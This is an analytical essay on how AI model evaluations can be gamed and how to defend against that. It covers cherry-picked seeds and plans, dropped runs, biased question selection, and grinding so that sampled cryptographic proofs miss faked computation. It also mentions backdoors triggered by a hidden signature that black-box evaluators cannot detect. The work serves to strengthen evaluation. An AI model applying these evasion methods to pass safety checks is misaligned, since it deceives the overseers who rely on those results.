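A random sample represents only the list it was drawn from. An owner could write 1,200 questions, drop the 200 that are hardest for a favoured model, and commit to the rest. Even if the owner followed every later step honestly and every sampled question was excellent, outsiders could not learn from the sample what had been left out.

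Elections have the same weakness, but officials can limit it. Colorado counties must keep their list of ballots independently of the voting machines, check that the two totals match, and store the ballots in sealed containers with a record of who has handled them. An accurate list matters because, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), the most efficient audits can lose their guarantee if the listed batch sizes are wrong by a proportion similar to the margin of victory. One critic of the Texas audit demanded every chain-of-custody record, and such records do address a problem that sampling can't.

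A private benchmark usually has no independent record of how many questions its owner wrote or why the owner kept some and dropped others. The benchmark can therefore be badly biased even if every question in it is good. Wohnig and colleagues describe two models that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the owner keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second zero. A random sample of those tasks would show the same result, and reviewers who judged the tasks one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

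## What can still be gamed once the seed is fixed?

Taking the seed from a public beacon stops an evaluator from picking a lucky one, but the evaluator can still game the result in at least five other ways. Cryptography works well against one of them, changing the model or its settings after the draw. Dealing with the others mostly requires statistics or an outsider who keeps count of what the evaluator does.

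| Remaining freedom | What the evaluator gains | What answers it best |
|---|---|---|
| Register many plans and show one | A new seed for every plan | An outsider who counts registrations |
| Drop a bad run as a technical failure | A higher average | An outside log of every start, and a fixed rule for missing runs |
| Change the model or settings after the draw | A new result from the same seed | Cryptographic commitments to both, checked by a proof or a rerun |
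| Tune on the same test beforehand | A score that won't carry over to new questions | An outside evaluator with fresh questions, or a statistical limit on queries |
| Rerun until small differences between machines help | Slightly different answers from the same seed | Averaging, or exact arithmetic |

### Why abandoned attempts have to count

An evaluator who registers ten slightly different plans for the 30-question benchmark gets a new beacon seed for each. The evaluator can then run all ten, publish the best result, and still expect a score of 58%, the same as without a beacon. The other nine plans would be the only evidence of this, which is why the NoCherry protocol of Karamuk and colleagues allows one registration per agreed name.

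An evaluator can also game the result on a smaller scale by dropping runs. If the plan calls for ten runs and the evaluator drops the two lowest, claiming they crashed, the average of the other eight will be 1.7 points too high. A plan can limit this by requiring crashed runs to be restarted with the same seed. It can also require the evaluator to report two averages, one that gives each missing run the lowest possible score and one that gives it the highest.

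The Discovery Certification Protocol, which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, applies stricter bookkeeping to AI research agents. It tests whether an agent's experiments really led to its result:

1. **Registration.** Before the agent starts, the researchers fix the task, model, tools, budget, baseline, stopping rule and statistical analysis.
2. **Sealed scoring.** The agent commits to its final output before anyone sees how it scores on a private test. The output must beat the baseline by a registered margin.
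3. **Recovery.** Fresh agents get the same starting information but none of the experimental results. If any of them reaches roughly the same score, the claim fails.
4. **Feedback (optional).** Further agents continue from a saved point with either real measurements or uninformative messages, to see whether the measurements help.

Each check has a small chance of passing a claim that should fail. The protocol adds these chances up in an error budget, which was 5% in two of the published audits. Every audit that researchers start uses part of the budget they set aside, even if they never finish it. For example, if each start uses one percentage point of a 5% budget, they get five starts.

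The recovery check shows why researchers shouldn't be able to abandon audits without consequence. In four of the main audits, 96 fresh agents attempted the recovery and none succeeded, which puts the success rate of another attempt below 4.7% with 99% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, all 96 would fail only 0.7% of the time. But at that rate, a researcher who could abandon each audit at the first success and start another without disclosing it would have a 14% chance of getting an audit with no successes within 20 tries. A beacon wouldn't prevent this, because all 20 audits could use perfectly random seeds.

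Dropping a run would have been tempting in one published audit, which used data about yacht hulls. A protected measurement changed during one of its 60 pairs of control runs. Ning and colleagues analysed the other 59 pairs but recorded the check as incomplete. This made little difference, since the main effect in that test was too uncertain to pass anyway. In another audit, they amended the rule for timeouts and reported the same verdict under both versions.

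So far these are demonstrations. Ning and colleagues collected and checked their own records and issued no formal certificate. A certificate would require an independent authority to approve the plan, hold the private test and record every start. The bookkeeping is affordable, as two of the audits took 419 and 504 model sessions and cost $54 and $61.

### What a proof of an evaluation establishes

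A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an AI evaluation, the secret is usually the model's weights:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions and writes every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers.
3. A program produces a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and satisfies all the equations.
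4. Anyone can check the proof, usually far faster than the developer can produce it.

A valid proof establishes that a particular model gave particular outputs on particular inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to bundle such proofs into a verified benchmark score. They also proposed letting customers later demand a proof for a single answer, to check that the developer hadn't swapped in a cheaper model.

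The proof can't establish that the developer made no other runs. A developer can produce ten valid proofs and delete nine, because each proof describes only one calculation. A model trained to do well on one particular benchmark would also pass every check, as South and colleagues acknowledge.

The seed has to be part of the proved statement too, or the developer could still search for lucky random draws. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, includes the seed, which the client supplies and which determines the random draws. If the seed came from a beacon after registration, each plan would have only one provable score, so the developer could keep the plan hidden but couldn't change its score.

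FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic, doesn't check random sampling, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with it. It also accepts a truncated reply as valid, so a developer could cut the harmful end off an answer in a safety test.

### Grinding inside a proof

Proving only part of a calculation takes less work, but it brings back the problem of who picks the part. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a model's calculation into parts and commit to the values that pass between them. They then prove the first and last parts and a random sample of the rest.

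If a hash of the commitments selects the sample, a dishonest developer can grind by faking one part, checking which parts the hash selects, and changing the fake until the sample misses it. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At that speed, a developer needs about 100 attempts, or just over a second, to evade a sample that would catch the fake 99% of the time.

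Like NoCherry, they propose recording one set of commitments before a fresh number from the auditor or a beacon selects the sample, and allowing no new draw on a retry. They let whoever runs the service decide the penalty for a developer who refuses to continue.

### What proofs cost in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove one inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that zkLLM, a specialised system also from 2024, took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

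General-purpose tools improved the following year, when *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the proving time for GPT-2 from 3,601 seconds to 599, although a specialised system needed only about 22. Papers in 2026 covered larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated what it would take to prove a test score for a model with 13 billion parameters, and *Maverick* (2026) reports a proving time for FlashProve on Llama 4, which has about 400 billion parameters.

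| System | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | One pass over 512 tokens (fragments of text) | 131 seconds | Adds up separately measured operations |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Doesn't keep the weights secret |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 seconds | Would catch a single false part 1.9% of the time |
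| FlashProve | 400 billion | One token after a prompt of 1,024 | 58.8 seconds | Doesn't check sampling |

These times can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, but they show that proving a whole evaluation is now possible for a fairly large model. Proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each with Sable would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $32. Proving ten runs of a 30-question mathematics test, with 16,384 tokens per answer, would take 33 hours and cost about $80.

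Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. But anyone with enough hardware can rerun those models directly, so a proof mainly helps people without that hardware.

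Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the values inside a model and opens only a sampled path through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues also list secure hardware, which requires trust in the chip maker, and replicated runs, which require at least one honest operator.

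### The same seed on another machine

Computers round the numbers inside a language model, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. As Solberg explains, the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once. If the difference in rounding changes one token, it can alter everything the model writes after it.

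An evaluator could rerun the registered seed with different batch sizes until the score improved. Naming the hardware and software in the plan helps, and so does averaging scores. Measured scores have differed by several points between computing clusters, though luck probably explains part of the difference.

Sable removes the drift by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most probable next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A proved score is for the whole-number version, so it doesn't describe the model users get unless the developer serves that version.

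### Tuning on the test beforehand

A developer can still spend months adjusting a model to the test questions, and neither a beacon seed nor a proof would reveal it. One solution is to choose the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor first fixes the scoring rule and an acceptable range, the developer commits to the model, and the auditor then reveals the questions. The developer proves the resulting score without revealing the weights.

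Fixing the seed works only once per set of questions, because a developer whose model fails can adjust it and try again. The auditor therefore needs new questions for the next attempt and a record of the failure. The auditor could also pick questions that favour or harm the model, unless a randomness beacon selects them from a pool fixed in advance.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a statistical method for answering many queries about one held-out dataset, which can make a private test last longer. The developer measures a model on practice data, and the evaluator privately compares that score with the model's score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the evaluator repeats the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, the evaluator gives the held-out score with random noise added. The evaluator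 can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers, and the queries end when they run out.

One experiment used data whose labels were pure noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Repeated use of an ordinary held-out set produced an apparent accuracy above 60%, while the accuracy reported with the new method stayed close to 50%.

Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of different models that the developer could end up with, so more answers leave more room for an inflated score. If the developer asked nothing, a standard bound for 2,000 held-out questions gives 95% confidence that the final score is at most 2.7 points too high. The limit rises to 5.0 points after ten answers and to 13.4 after a hundred. These are worst cases, and most developers would gain much less.

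### What averaging leaves for a beacon to do

The simplest defence against seed selection is to fix the number of runs in advance, publish all of them, and report the mean with its uncertainty. If an evaluator averages m runs and secretly picks the best of k such averages, the expected gain is cₖσ/√m. The table shows this gain for an evaluator with enough computing time for 100 runs of the 30-question benchmark.

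| What the evaluator reports | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The best of 100 single runs | 13.2 points |
| The best of ten averages of 10 runs | 2.6 points |
| The best of five averages of 20 runs | 1.4 points |
| The better of two averages of 50 runs | 0.4 points |
| The average of all 100 runs | 0 points |

Averaging ten runs already removes about four-fifths of the gain. The usual 95% margin of error for that average is about 3.8 points, so the remaining 2.6 points would seldom mislead a reader who takes the margin into account. If runs take little compute and the score is used only to compare models, a beacon adds little.

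A pass mark changes this. Suppose a safety rule allows a failure rate of 2%, and a model has a true failure rate of 2.2% on every prompt. An average over ten runs of 500 prompts will be at or below the limit about 18% of the time. An evaluator who secretly produces five such averages has a 63% chance of getting at least one pass. Taking the seeds from a beacon and registering a single plan would keep the chance at 18%.

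A beacon is also worth using when each run is too expensive to repeat, as with training a large model. It is the natural choice when the random value selects what outsiders will inspect, such as questions from a private test or parts of a long calculation, because averaging can't help there.

### Disclosure or enforcement

The case for relying on disclosure is that it takes almost no extra work. A developer who has already made the runs can publish every score in a table, and readers can calculate the average and spread themselves. There is also little evidence that developers deliberately search for lucky seeds, so clearer reporting may fix much of the problem.

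Readers can partly check a published lead even when the developer discloses nothing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether a lead could have come from choosing among an assumed number of hidden variants. A lead that fails the test may still be genuine, and failing doesn't show that anyone hid variants. The best-of-k formula gives a rough version of this test. On a 500-question benchmark where runs have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, picking the best of ten runs would explain a lead of 2 points, but a lead of 3 would take about 60 hidden runs.

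The case for enforcement is that voluntary disclosure depends on the people with the most to hide. *GardenBench* (2026) describes evaluation as largely done behind closed doors, so developers can publish the benchmarks that suit their models and leave out the rest. An honest developer who reports an average then looks worse than a rival who reports a maximum. Pardasani and Singh argue that public commitments would also spare other researchers from rechecking developers' claims. That is only partly true, since somebody would still have to run the registry, verify participants' identities and rule on crashes.

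For ordinary benchmarks, a full table of runs seems enough. Enforcement is easier to justify when a test decides whether a company may release a model, because one false pass could be worth a great deal. Even then, an outside party's log of every run started would probably prevent more abuse than a cryptographic proof of the finished run.

An outside evaluator who runs the whole test on unseen questions doesn't need most of these safeguards, but still needs some. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can build in a secret behaviour that only a valid digital signature in the input will trigger. An evaluator who can only send questions to the model has no practical way to find it. Such an evaluator also can't be sure that the public will get the same model, though a commitment to the weights and occasional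 proofs could be used to check this.
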